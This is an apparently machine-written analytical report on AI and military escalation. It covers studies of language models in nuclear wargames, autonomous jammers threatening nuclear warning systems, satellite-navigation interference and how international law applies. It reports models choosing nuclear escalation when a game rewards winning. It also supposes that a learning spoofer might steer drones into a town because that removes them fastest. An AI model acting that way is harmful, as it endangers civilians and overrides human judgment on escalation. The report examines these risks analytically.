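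The closest thing to a replication gave a different result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game with AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, and at first they also set their own goals. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

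League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the escalation comes more from the game's goals than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the form of the moves, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They argue that a few hundred runs with one model could settle the question.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation, which is that models learn from published texts on nuclear strategy, and these contain much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat. Both explanations could be true, since a model might have learned escalatory reasoning and apply it mainly when a game rewards winning.

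### One decision at a time

In a larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on single decisions, using multiple-choice questions that included 76 scenarios about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were either a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

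This looks very different from Payne's 95%, but Payne counted games, while Jensen and colleagues counted individual answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The counting method therefore explains much of the gap, and the rest presumably comes from differences in rules, scenarios and models.

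The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to every model five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell whether the model would give the same answer again. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31%) than when advising the United States (10%), which may partly reflect real differences in policy between states.

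Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so their study can't show whether people would have been calmer. They cite an earlier wargame of a conflict between the United States and China, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### From language models to jammers and governments

None of this measures how a jammer would behave, because a jammer's software has not been trained on books about deterrence. Its k depends on its rules or reward and on how well it measures the signals it receives. To estimate k, engineers would have to connect the two sides' actual systems, or good copies of them, and observe how they interact.

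It is also doubtful that language models can stand in for governments. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame for NATO about the Arctic in which an AI played the adversary, guided by a simple model of Russian priorities. The AI put real pressure on the human players, but NSI says current models tend to behave like highly rational states and can leave out a leader's psychology, a regime's interests and political volatility. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour that drives wars.

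The games do bear directly on the advice a military staff might get from a language model. This matters in practice because the US military reportedly used Claude within Maven during the war in Iran. Even here, the results suggest that a model's advice depends on its goal and how the question is put, as well as on the model itself.

### The case that AI does not destabilise

One good reason to doubt that AI makes crises more dangerous is that governments may find the loss of a machine easier to accept than the loss of a crew. Kunertova cites a 2022 wargame study by Erik Lin-Greenberg as evidence that attacks on large drones are less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Gulf, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate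 to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Shooting down a drone may be less likely to bring retaliation than shooting down a crewed aircraft, but governments may also take more risks with drones because they are more willing to lose them. Suppose that retaliation is one-fifth as likely when the aircraft is a drone, but drones are shot down ten times as often. Retaliation would then happen twice as often overall. There is no good estimate of either number, so it is unclear whether drones make crises less dangerous.

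Better information could also calm leaders. In the invented crisis, more accurate software would have recognised that the coastal radar was no threat, and better sensors might have shown B that no bombers were following the patrol aircraft. If overestimates push k above 1, better measurement lowers it. But better information calms leaders only when the truth is reassuring and they believe their systems. Better surveillance by one side may also make the other fear for its forces, especially its nuclear ones.

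According to Stefanick, the electronic warfare systems of all modern armed forces rely heavily on autonomous algorithms refined over decades, and no war is known to have started because two of these systems reacted to each other. This history is only partly reassuring. Stefanick notes that NATO's opponents in Iraq and Afghanistan had little ability to conduct electronic attacks, so those wars rarely tested two capable systems against each other. Software that learns during a mission is also too new to have much of a record.

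Kunertova's main conclusion is that using AI offensively does not, by itself, raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The workshop participants expected governments to respond to the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, whether or not the attacker had used AI. They considered nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an attack by an AI-powered swarm. Kahn similarly calls it a myth that the main risks of military AI lie in the technology itself. She is more concerned about people relying on it too much, which she thinks could contribute to accidents and even unintended conflict.

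The workshop provides limited evidence for this conclusion. Experts met in Washington for an off-the-record discussion of one drone attack and focused mainly on what NATO should do. Officers in Moscow might rank the same steps differently, and both groups might choose differently if their radar screens were blank and they had only a few minutes to decide.

Kunertova's conclusion also concerns deliberate choices. She accepts that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can increase the risk of inadvertent escalation, so her findings are compatible with the fear of a chain reaction. Even if leaders judge an attack only by its damage, automated systems may still cause damage that no leader ordered.

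She recommends that NATO agree on its escalation thresholds and give commanders some authority in advance to act when time is short, because an alliance that cannot decide may also make a crisis worse. This would speed up NATO's responses. In the feedback model, faster responses are safe if they are weaker than the actions that prompted them and dangerous if they are stronger.

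## Interference with nuclear warning, satellites and navigation

The danger of a jamming incident depends partly on what it disrupts. A state that loses a coastal radar may fear an air raid, while one that can no longer watch for nuclear missiles, or send orders to its own, may fear that it is about to lose the ability to retaliate. Some of the systems used for nuclear warning and command also support ordinary military operations, which gives an opponent a reason to attack them in a conventional war.

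### How nuclear warnings and orders travel

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, links and procedures a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. The American version is the best documented, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that it consists of 250 separate systems. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes its basic requirement as "always/never": the military must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and it must never be possible for anyone to launch without one.

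An intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than half an hour. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it. Warning officers check whether the two agree, because they rely on different physics and are unlikely to be wrong in the same way. If the president orders a response, the order can travel by telephone line, undersea cable, satellite or aircraft, including the Navy's E-6B, which relays orders to submarines.

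A second type of sensor helps officers rule out false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that satellites and radars each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day only about once in a million days. If jamming blinds the radars, officers must either wait for confirmation that the radars cannot provide or rely on the satellites alone, whose false alarms are 1,000 times as common as joint ones.

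### Equipment with two jobs

Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines a 2011 US Strategic Command document that later instructions may have replaced. It shows that the same infrared satellites and ground station produce two kinds of warning. Warnings to national leaders should contain almost no errors. Troops in a region may have only minutes before a short-range missile lands, so they accept more false alarms in exchange for faster warnings.

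| System | Nuclear job | Other job |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared warning satellites | Detect missiles launched at the United States | Warn troops of short-range missiles |
| Upgraded radars in California, Greenland and Britain | Track incoming missiles | Guide missile defences, track satellites |
| AEHF communications satellites | Carry orders to nuclear forces | Carry messages for conventional forces |

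US warning satellites looked only for nuclear-armed missiles until the mid-1980s, according to James Acton, co-director of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear policy programme, quoted in The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War*. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a CSIS study, attributes their added use for conventional missile warning to convenience, lower costs and flexibility. But an enemy that fires conventional missiles at an American base now has a reason to blind these satellites, because the base depends on them for warning.

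### Acton's entanglement argument

The idea that a conventional war could accidentally threaten nuclear forces goes back at least to a 1991 book by Barry Posen, which Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the main works on the subject. Acton developed the idea for command systems in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), where "entanglement" means the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities.

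Suppose that A and B are fighting a conventional war, and A disables a satellite that B uses to direct both its ships and its nuclear forces. Acton calls this an "incidental attack" because A wanted only to win the naval battle, but B cannot know A's intentions. He describes three reasons B might escalate. B might fear that it will lose its nuclear weapons unless it uses them soon, which is the usual meaning of crisis instability. It might mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning". Or, if B plans to destroy some of A's nuclear weapons before A can fire them, it might act while it still has the sensors and links it needs, before what Acton calls the "damage-limitation window" closes.

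Acton later added a preface because readers had misunderstood this third mechanism. He thinks an American attempt to disarm Russia or China would almost certainly fail, but that leaders might not fully understand this and so might be reluctant to give up the option.

In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), Acton argues that the danger is growing because non-nuclear weapons can reach more nuclear warning and communication systems, more of these systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear purposes, and military doctrines envision attacking them. The United States has also cut its backups to save money. In 2018, Acton wrote in *War on the Rocks* that the country would soon depend on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground systems and aircraft as backup.

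Spreading the nuclear mission across more satellites would make the loss of any one less alarming. *Modernizing space-based nuclear command, control, and communications* (Hays and Mineiro, 2024) quotes the head of the US Space Force asking how many satellites an enemy would have to shoot down if 400 of them shared the mission. Adding satellites would not, however, separate nuclear from conventional traffic.

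### What a jammer can reach

Acton's 2019 essay lists anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks and precision munitions as the threats, and does not mention jamming. Applying his argument to jammers is an inference, and it works better for some types of equipment than others.

An infrared satellite detects heat, so a radio jammer cannot blind its sensor. A jammer would have to disrupt the radio link that carries the satellite's data to the ground or the one that carries commands up to it. Many of these satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a jammer on an aircraft is about as far from the satellite as the ground station sending the commands. If both transmit 10 watts but the station's dish concentrates its power 10,000 times more strongly towards the satellite, the jamming arrives with one ten-thousandth of the commands' power. A small battlefield jammer is therefore unlikely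 to disrupt the upward link by accident.

A large dish aimed at a satellite can interfere with its signals. In 2024 a board of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, examined complaints from several European countries about interference with their satellites. It found that the interfering signals appeared to come from ground stations in the areas of Moscow, Kaliningrad and Pavlovka. The satellites were commercial ones that carry television, among other things, and were probably easier to disrupt than hardened military satellites.

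The downward link is easier to jam if the jammer can get close to the ground station. A jammer 36 kilometres away is 1,000 times closer than the satellite, so at equal power its signal arrives a million times stronger, before antennas are taken into account. The station's dish points at the sky and rejects much of the jamming signal. The main American stations are also far from any likely battlefield, but Hayes lists smaller ones in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received satellite data directly in 2011. These warned troops in their regions, so jamming one would not have cut off warnings to the president.

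Ground radars and local radio links are easier targets for a jammer on an aircraft, especially those near a coast or border. The danger for Russia and China is harder to judge because outsiders know much less about their backup systems.

### What autonomy changes

The threat libraries that Bronk describes let a jammer identify a radar's type. An entry does not include who receives the radar's data or whether a nuclear commander depends on them, unless an analyst has added that information. A radar that tracks both conventional and nuclear missiles may well transmit the same pulses for both purposes, so even perfect classification of the signal would not establish whether the radar has a nuclear role.

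A human operator with the same library would have the same gap, but could notice that the radar is at an unusual site, ask an intelligence officer or wait for orders. Software that begins jamming within a second does none of this unless its designers provided for it. One mistaken rule could also affect every aircraft that carries the software.

Reinforcement learning may add to the risk. If a jammer's reward rises with the number of messages it disrupts, the jammer will tend to favour busy links, and a link that serves both nuclear and conventional forces may be one of the busiest. This is plausible given how the method works, but nobody has published a test of it.

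Acton's simplest remedy is to make officers and officials more aware of entanglement, so that they avoid attacking entangled systems and do not assume the worst when they lose one themselves. To apply this to an autonomous jammer, somebody would have to give it a list of forbidden frequencies and places. The list would be incomplete, because states keep secret which links carry their nuclear orders. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this would not prevent a machine from jamming the sensors that inform that decision.

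### Whether it has happened

Neither Acton's 2019 essay nor the Congressional Research Service's account of nuclear command, control and communications gives a real example of an incidental attack that blinded nuclear warning, by jamming or any other means. The latter does report that Pentagon officials consider an attack on these systems highly escalatory. In 2018 the United States threatened that it might respond with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on them. Acton considers that threat disproportionate and thinks opponents might dismiss it as bluster.

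The closest public case came in May 2024, when Ukrainian drones damaged a ballistic missile warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This is some evidence that governments can tolerate such a loss, but Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia had no reason to think the attack was the start of a Ukrainian nuclear strike. Russia would have found the same damage harder to interpret during a war with the United States.

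AI might also make a false reading less likely. NTI (2025), a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, lists greater confidence in warnings among AI's opportunities and new pathways to escalation among its risks. Kunertova recommends that NATO diversify its early-warning systems, which would make it less dependent on any one system that an opponent could jam.

### Finding missiles and submarines

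Surveillance could create a similar fear without jamming. Russia and China put some of their nuclear missiles on lorries and in submarines so that an enemy cannot find them all. If AI helps an enemy find them, Russia or China may decide to fire the missiles before the enemy can destroy them.

A launcher carried on a lorry is hard to track because it moves. At 40 kilometres per hour, a launcher photographed 30 minutes ago could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If satellites pass every three minutes, the area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres. More satellites shorten the gap between pictures, and software can search each picture before the next one arrives. The attacker also has to keep track of the launcher while the attacking missile is in flight.

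Finding most launchers is still not enough. Suppose a state has 100 of them and an attacker's chance of destroying each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each of about 100 launchers should expect about ten to survive, each with at least one nuclear missile. That ought to deter a sensible government. But the launchers' owner does not know the attacker's success rate and may fear that it is 99.9%. It also matters whether each launcher's survival is independent of the others', since one intelligence failure could save many launchers and one stolen map could expose them all.

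*Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a commentary pimpale published on a personal site, states that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons during peacetime. Satellite tracking therefore matters only after a state raises its alert and sends them out. The commentary argues that AI could then locate most of them, although states could prepare tunnels and decoys relatively quickly. If so, a state that fears surveillance has a reason to disperse its launchers early in a crisis, and the opponent's satellites would detect them leaving.

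AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a state with a lead in AI might be able to launch a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. The argument depends on AI cutting the cost of military hardware by about 90%, so it relies on a forecast about manufacturing as much as about surveillance.

Submarines are harder to find than lorries because radar and light penetrate only a short way into seawater. Navies therefore search for them mainly by sound. Machine learning may pick out a faint engine from ocean noise, but only if the sound reaches a microphone. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has less reason to fire its land-based missiles early, provided it can still send the submarines orders.

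### Hiding from the search

Decoys draw some of the attacker's limited supply of warheads away from real launchers. If the 100 launchers move among 400 convincing decoys and the attacker has 200 warheads, it will destroy about 40 launchers on average. Better software might help the attacker tell decoys from launchers, but the owner could then improve the decoys. A sample research proposal published by the Stanton Foundation (2021) describes two camps of researchers, one that thinks technology inherently favours the attacker and another that thinks sensible investment can protect even a small arsenal.

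Jamming can also protect launchers from radar satellites. A jammer's advantage over a radar grows with the square of the distance between them, so it would be 100 times greater against a radar 500 kilometres up than against the same radar 50 kilometres away. But the searcher can use the noise to work out roughly where to look, unless the defender also jams empty countryside. The noise may also alarm the searcher, who cannot easily tell whether the launchers are hiding or preparing to fire.

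Another possible response is to launch as soon as sensors detect an attack. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon claimed in December 2025 that China was making progress towards this, but notes that a Chinese policy document falls short of confirming it. A state that plans to launch this early depends far more on its warning sensors than one that plans to absorb an attack and respond later. Surveillance that threatens a state's missiles could therefore make jamming its radars more dangerous, by pushing it towards early launch.

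### Civil aircraft and ships

Interference with satellite navigation is already common, and aviation bodies measure it. Navigation satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so the signal from a jammer 200 kilometres from an aircraft is 10,000 times as strong when it arrives as a satellite signal sent at the same power. The aircraft's upward-facing antenna reduces the effect. But an airliner at an altitude of 11 kilometres is in direct line of sight of ground transmitters up to about 370 kilometres away, so a jammer meant for drones near a front line can affect airliners over another country.

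Deliberate interference with satellite navigation began rising rapidly in late 2023 and now causes thousands of events a day, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) by CANSO, the association of air navigation providers. Sweden and five neighbouring countries reported that interference disrupted nearly 123,000 flights by 365 airlines between January and April 2025 (GPS World, *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*, 2025). They traced it to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. In April alone, it disrupted almost 43,000 flights, or 27.4% of the region's traffic, according to Charter97 (2025).

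The effects of interference can persist after an aircraft leaves the affected area. Aircraft broadcast a code for how precise their position data is. ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, published an analysis of 397 transatlantic flights that encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About 74% returned to a good code once they left the area, and others recovered while crossing Europe. About 10%, some 40 aircraft, were still broadcasting the lowest code when they reached the Atlantic.

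Counts based on pilots' reports are probably far too low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to landing, according to the RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The foundation also relays an estimate that the real number is 50 times as high, or about 300,000. The problem extends well beyond Europe. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the airlines' association IATA, lists affected airspace around Iceland, Brazil, Delhi and Yangon.

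Some of this interference is deliberate. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas ties much of the Russian activity directly to the war in Ukraine. In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), he judges that signals from Kaliningrad and the Estonian border are more likely to be offensive. Ordinary jammers can cause all of these effects, and the figures above include no identified case of AI choosing the target.

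Ships use the same satellites. In March 2025 the UN agencies for shipping, aviation and telecommunications jointly expressed grave concern about interference with satellite navigation. Three months later, during fighting between Israel and Iran, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided near the Strait of Hormuz. Tracking data had placed the Front Eagle on land in Iran two days before the collision. This false position shows that there was interference in the area, but not that it caused the collision, which the United Arab Emirates preliminarily attributed to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

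## Existing international law on jamming and military AI

No treaty deals specifically with jammers that act on their own, so older and broader rules have to cover them. To see how far they do, suppose ten attack drones fly towards a military base on the edge of a town. The base's autonomous jammer detects them and, without anyone's approval, starts transmitting on the frequencies they use for control and satellite navigation. Most of the drones crash. The transmission also silences the radio network that a nearby hospital uses to direct its ambulances, and disrupts satellite navigation on a foreign airliner overhead.

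The rules that apply depend on whether there is a war. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct only in armed conflict. Radio law exists mainly for peacetime, and a few agreements between rivals cover encounters that could lead from peace to war. In the first case, the base belongs to a state at war with the drones' owner.

### When jamming is an attack

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, contains the most detailed rules on protecting civilians during fighting. The United States and Israel have not joined it. But a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), describes the protocol's main rules on the conduct of hostilities as customary law, which all states must follow.

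Several of the strictest rules apply only to an "attack". CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, quotes Article 49's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A commander defending a base can therefore be carrying out an attack in the legal sense. If jamming is not an attack, the commander must still direct it at military objectives and take "constant care" to spare civilians, but the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, does not apply.

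Radio waves from a jammer do not normally damage a receiver, so the legal argument is about the consequences of the jamming. In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Ghent University researcher Maxime Nijs notes that lawyers have traditionally not treated jamming radio communications or television as an attack, because nobody would expect it to cause physical harm. He considers jamming attack drones different because the defender expects some of them to crash.

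The military lawyer William Boothby disagrees. He calls such measures "parrying operations", because the defender deflects the enemy's violence without choosing where it lands. Nijs replies that foreseeable harm is enough, even if the defender does not control the point of impact. Nijs's view seems stronger. If the base shot the drones down with a gun, this would plainly be an act of violence in defence, and wreckage could fall on the same town. It would be odd for the townspeople to lose the protection of the proportionality rule because the defender used a radio transmitter instead.

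The hospital's radio network raises a different problem, because it stops working without physical damage. States have debated this mostly in relation to cyber operations. Biggio and Kastelic found that 24 states mention the notion of attack in their published positions on cyberspace. Six require physical harm or something close to it, while 12 take a wider view that can include disabling a system. The other six either do not elaborate or want further study. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes the wider view.

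Israel is among the six that take the narrow view. It counts a loss of function as an attack only if physical damage causes it or is expected to follow from it, for example when cutting the power to a military airfield makes an aircraft crash. In its position, published on the Cyber Policy Portal, Israel also says that certain types of electronic warfare have never counted as attacks. One of the wider positions covers equipment that stops providing its service "whether temporarily or permanently, reversibly or not". If the same reasoning applied to radio, it would cover most successful jamming.

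Applying it to radio is an inference, though, since these governments were writing about computer networks. A 2023 paper from Denmark's defence college, Forsvarsakademiet, said that how IHL applies to specific effects of electronic warfare still needed clarification. Under the wide view, routine jamming of an enemy's field radios would also count as an attack. That might matter less than it appears, because there is little civilian harm to weigh if only soldiers use those radios.

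### Weighing the harm to civilians

The principle of distinction forbids a commander from directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects. In the invented case, the commander aims the jammer at the drones, which are military objectives. The effects on the hospital and the airliner are incidental, even if the commander foresaw them.

Spoofing could change this. Nijs writes that a defender who deliberately steered the drones into civilian buildings would clearly violate the principle. An autonomous spoofer that can choose where a drone comes down therefore needs limits on where it may bring drones down, as well as on which frequencies it may use. Otherwise it might learn to send drones into a town because that removes them fastest.

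Proportionality compares the civilian harm expected from an attack with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the commander expects the jammer to divert eight of the ten drones, and each diverted drone has a 5% chance of hitting a home. The chance that at least one hits a home is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If half the drones have guidance that jamming cannot affect, the jammer might divert only four. The chance of hitting a home then falls to about 19%, but the base gets half the protection and the hospital still loses its radio network.

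International humanitarian law does not set a percentage above which harm is excessive. Nijs argues that uncertainty about whether the jamming will work reduces the advantage a commander can claim, so the law permits less civilian harm. This is a problem for a jammer facing unfamiliar drones, because nobody knows in advance how well its response will work.

The dispute over loss of function comes up again when the commander decides what counts as harm. The table applies the two views of cyber operations to the invented case, assuming that jamming the drones is an attack.

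| Expected effect on civilians | If harm must be physical | If loss of function can count |
|---|---|---|
| A diverted drone hits a home | Counts | Counts |
| Ambulances arrive late and patients die | Deaths count if foreseeable | Deaths count if foreseeable |
| The hospital network fails for ten minutes and nobody is hurt | Probably does not count | May count as damage |
| The airliner loses satellite navigation but lands safely | Probably does not count | May count as damage |

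A commander must also take all feasible precautions to reduce civilian harm. According to Nijs, that could mean using guns or directed-energy weapons instead of jamming if they were available and likely to do less harm. The base could also use a directional antenna, lower the jamming power or leave the hospital's frequencies clear.

Article 57 of the protocol also requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the harm will be excessive. The jammer's sensors cannot detect that an airliner's navigation receiver has failed, and they may not show that a silent radio channel belongs to a hospital. A person at the base could take a call from the hospital or air traffic control and switch the jammer off. This is a practical reason to keep a supervisor even where nobody approves each transmission.

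If the state that sent the drones knows or should know about the jammer, it must also take it into account when estimating its military advantage. Nijs suggests that the duty of constant care may require the state to use drones that can withstand known forms of interference, for example by having a second means of navigation. But he thinks the attacking state can exclude civilian harm caused by the jamming from its proportionality assessment, because the jamming is the defender's own attack.

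This division works only if jamming counts as an attack. If Boothby is right that it doesn't, and the attacker can still leave out harm caused by the defender's interference, neither side has to count harm to a home hit by a diverted drone when assessing proportionality. The people in the home would have to rely on the vaguer duty of constant care.

### The hospital's special protection

Hospitals have more protection than other civilian buildings. Article 12 of the protocol requires that medical units "be respected and protected at all times" and separately forbids attacks on them, which implies that respect means more than not attacking. Even a government that does not consider jamming a hospital's ambulance network an attack would therefore find it hard to justify doing so deliberately. A hospital used for acts harmful to the enemy can lose this protection, but normally only after a warning.

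In the invented case the interference was accidental, and the article does not make every accidental disturbance unlawful. But the commander's position changes once the hospital reports the problem. If the base can protect itself without using the ambulance frequencies, continuing to jam them is hard to reconcile with respect for medical services. A list of medical frequencies, prepared with the hospital beforehand and kept up to date, would avoid some of this difficulty.

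### Whether IHL already requires human control

These rules call for judgments about military advantage and excessive harm, and states disagree about whether that makes human control a legal requirement. Bruun and colleagues report that at the 2025 Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that international humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States considered human control and judgment useful guidance for complying with the law, but not an existing requirement. Most states agreed that the necessary level of control depends on the circumstances.

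Much depends on how long a commander's judgment about the base's jammer remains valid. If the commander checks the air traffic and the hospital's frequencies and then switches on automatic mode for ten minutes, the check is probably still accurate when the jammer transmits. If the jammer stays on for three weeks, the air traffic will have changed and the hospital may have changed its radios. The duty to take precautions is therefore a reason to limit how long and where the jammer can operate, even if no one has to approve each transmission.

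### Reviewing software that keeps changing

States should discover some of these problems before they field a system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a party that develops or acquires a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The phrase is broad enough to cover a jammer that brings down drones, even if lawyers disagree about whether jamming is an attack. Each state conducts its own review, and the article does not require it to publish the result.

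A review of the base's jammer might examine which signals it confuses, how far its interference spreads and whether a supervisor can stop it. The review covers the software as it was at the time, so if the jammer later learns a new response during a mission, it may do something no reviewer considered.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers weapons that are modified after passing a review. When it was published, engineers made most modifications deliberately. Applied literally to a jammer that learns, the guide would require a new review after every update. In 2019 the states in the Geneva talks endorsed guiding principles that repeat the duty to review new weapons but do not specify how to handle learning after deployment. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires new testing when machine learning changes how a system operates, though testing is only one part of a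 legal review.

Even the testing could be a heavy burden. To be 95% confident that the software wrongly jams a protected frequency in fewer than 1 in 1,000 activations, engineers would need about 3,000 trials without such an error, because software with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that many trials only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If ten aircraft each learned separately and updated their software after one flight a day, they would produce 70 versions a week, and testing every version would take 210,000 trials.

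The reasoning behind legal reviews also does not require a review of every change. Armed forces regularly add new radars to the threat libraries of ordinary jammers, and a new entry does not necessarily change the weapon's lawful uses. A more workable test is whether the change could alter the effects on which the first review relied. Learning to use ten times as much power or to transmit in a new frequency band would meet that test, though a slightly better estimate of a radar's pulse length probably would not.

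Fixed limits on power and frequency would make a jammer that learns easier to review, because reviewers could assess the worst it could do within those limits instead of predicting each response. But limits tight enough to make every response acceptable near a hospital might leave the jammer too weak to stop drones. The alternative is to switch learning off during missions and review new versions on the ground, which gives up much of the advantage of cognitive electronic warfare.

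According to Anews, the ICRC has also warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes it hard to comply with the rules that protect civilians. Repeated reviews would not solve this problem. Reviewers can approve a jammer for use in a desert, and a commander in a city can still have little idea of what it will do there.

### Radio law and the military exemption

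If there is no war and the drones are intruders whose owner is unknown, the main treaty that applies to the airliner is the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Article 45 requires all stations, "whatever their purpose", to operate without causing harmful interference to the lawful radio services of other member states. It does not distinguish between transmissions started by a person and those started by software, so a government cannot excuse interference by saying that its jammer acted on its own.

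Under the constitution, interference with radio navigation and other safety services is harmful if it endangers their functioning, while interference with other services must seriously degrade, obstruct or repeatedly interrupt them. Interference with the airliner's navigation could therefore count as harmful interference even if the pilots switched to another method and landed on time. The hospital's ambulance network is less clearly covered. Article 45 mainly covers interference between countries, so a hospital in the same country as the base would depend more on national law.

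Article 48 gives armed forces wide freedom over their own radio equipment and some obligation to avoid interfering with others. It states that member states "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations". Read alone, that sentence would let an air force jam any signal, but the next paragraph requires these installations to observe measures to prevent harmful interference "so far as possible".

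The words "so far as possible" leave much room for argument. A jammer is meant to interfere with the drones, but it may be able to avoid interfering with the airliner. If a narrow, low-power beam would stop the drones but the owner transmits in every direction at full power, the owner has not prevented interference so far as possible. A claim that only full power would have worked is harder to refute, because the evidence is usually secret.

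Spoofing may also violate Article 47, under which states agree to prevent false or deceptive distress, urgency, safety or identification signals. The article does not mention satellite navigation, so whether it covers a counterfeit navigation signal is a matter of interpretation.

In 2022 the ITU's members tried to prevent one kind of misuse of Article 48. *ITU 2022/ Resolution on military radio frequencies for national defence services* (Mirea, 2022) reports that a state invoking the article for a registered frequency must commit to using it for military installations and must withdraw the claim if that use ends. The ITU can ask for clarification, and a persistent dispute goes to its 12-member Radio Regulations Board. If the state appeals, the board's decision is on hold until the next world radio conference. The procedure covers frequency registration and does not define how much jamming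 the military exemption allows.

Enforcement is generally weak. Article 56 lets states settle disputes by negotiation, procedures in other treaties or arbitration. The ITU has no police and cannot switch off a transmitter. Lawyers also disagree about how far telecommunications law still applies between two states at war. The airliner in the invented case is foreign, so its state could still complain.

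### What happened when states complained about Russia

Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have tested these rules by complaining to the ITU about interference from Russian territory. The Radio Regulations Board considered their joint complaint in July 2025. According to Lithuania's communications regulator, in diena.lt's *Įpareigojo Rusiją nutraukti jos keliamus GPS radijo trikdžius*, Russia did not deny that the interference came from its side, but said that it needed to protect national infrastructure.

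According to the regulator, the board told Russia to stop interfering with satellite navigation immediately and to investigate Finnish and Lithuanian reports of interference with mobile communications. It rejected Russia's security argument as disproportionate and contrary to its obligations, and stressed that armed conflict between states does not justify ignoring those obligations. The decision is the clearest recent sign that a military purpose does not excuse jamming that affects countries outside the war. However, this account comes from one of the complainants, which had every reason to emphasise the findings in its favour.

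Russia does not seem to have complied. Inside GNSS reports that in November 2025 the board again urged Russia to "immediately cease any source of harmful interference" to satellite navigation in the four countries. The ITU (2026) lists another report on interference with navigation receivers among the agenda papers for the board's meeting in June and July 2026.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) went further in October 2025, when its assembly passed a resolution condemning interference from Russia and North Korea as a violation of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Deccan Herald's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) attributes the vote partly to growing American pressure, after President Trump had begun speaking more favourably of Ukraine. Such a resolution can isolate a government, but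 it is an uncertain way to enforce a rule because its passage can depend on political shifts like this one.

Some international guidance accepts that states will keep jamming and tries to limit the danger. In March 2025, the international telecommunication, aviation and maritime agencies (ITU, ICAO and IMO) jointly called on states to protect satellite navigation urgently, as summarised in IALA's *ITU ICAO IMO Joint Statement* (2026). According to IALA, an organisation for aids to marine navigation, the IMO's safety committee has separately urged states to minimise interference from their territory and asked them to consider warning ships about when and where known interference occurs.

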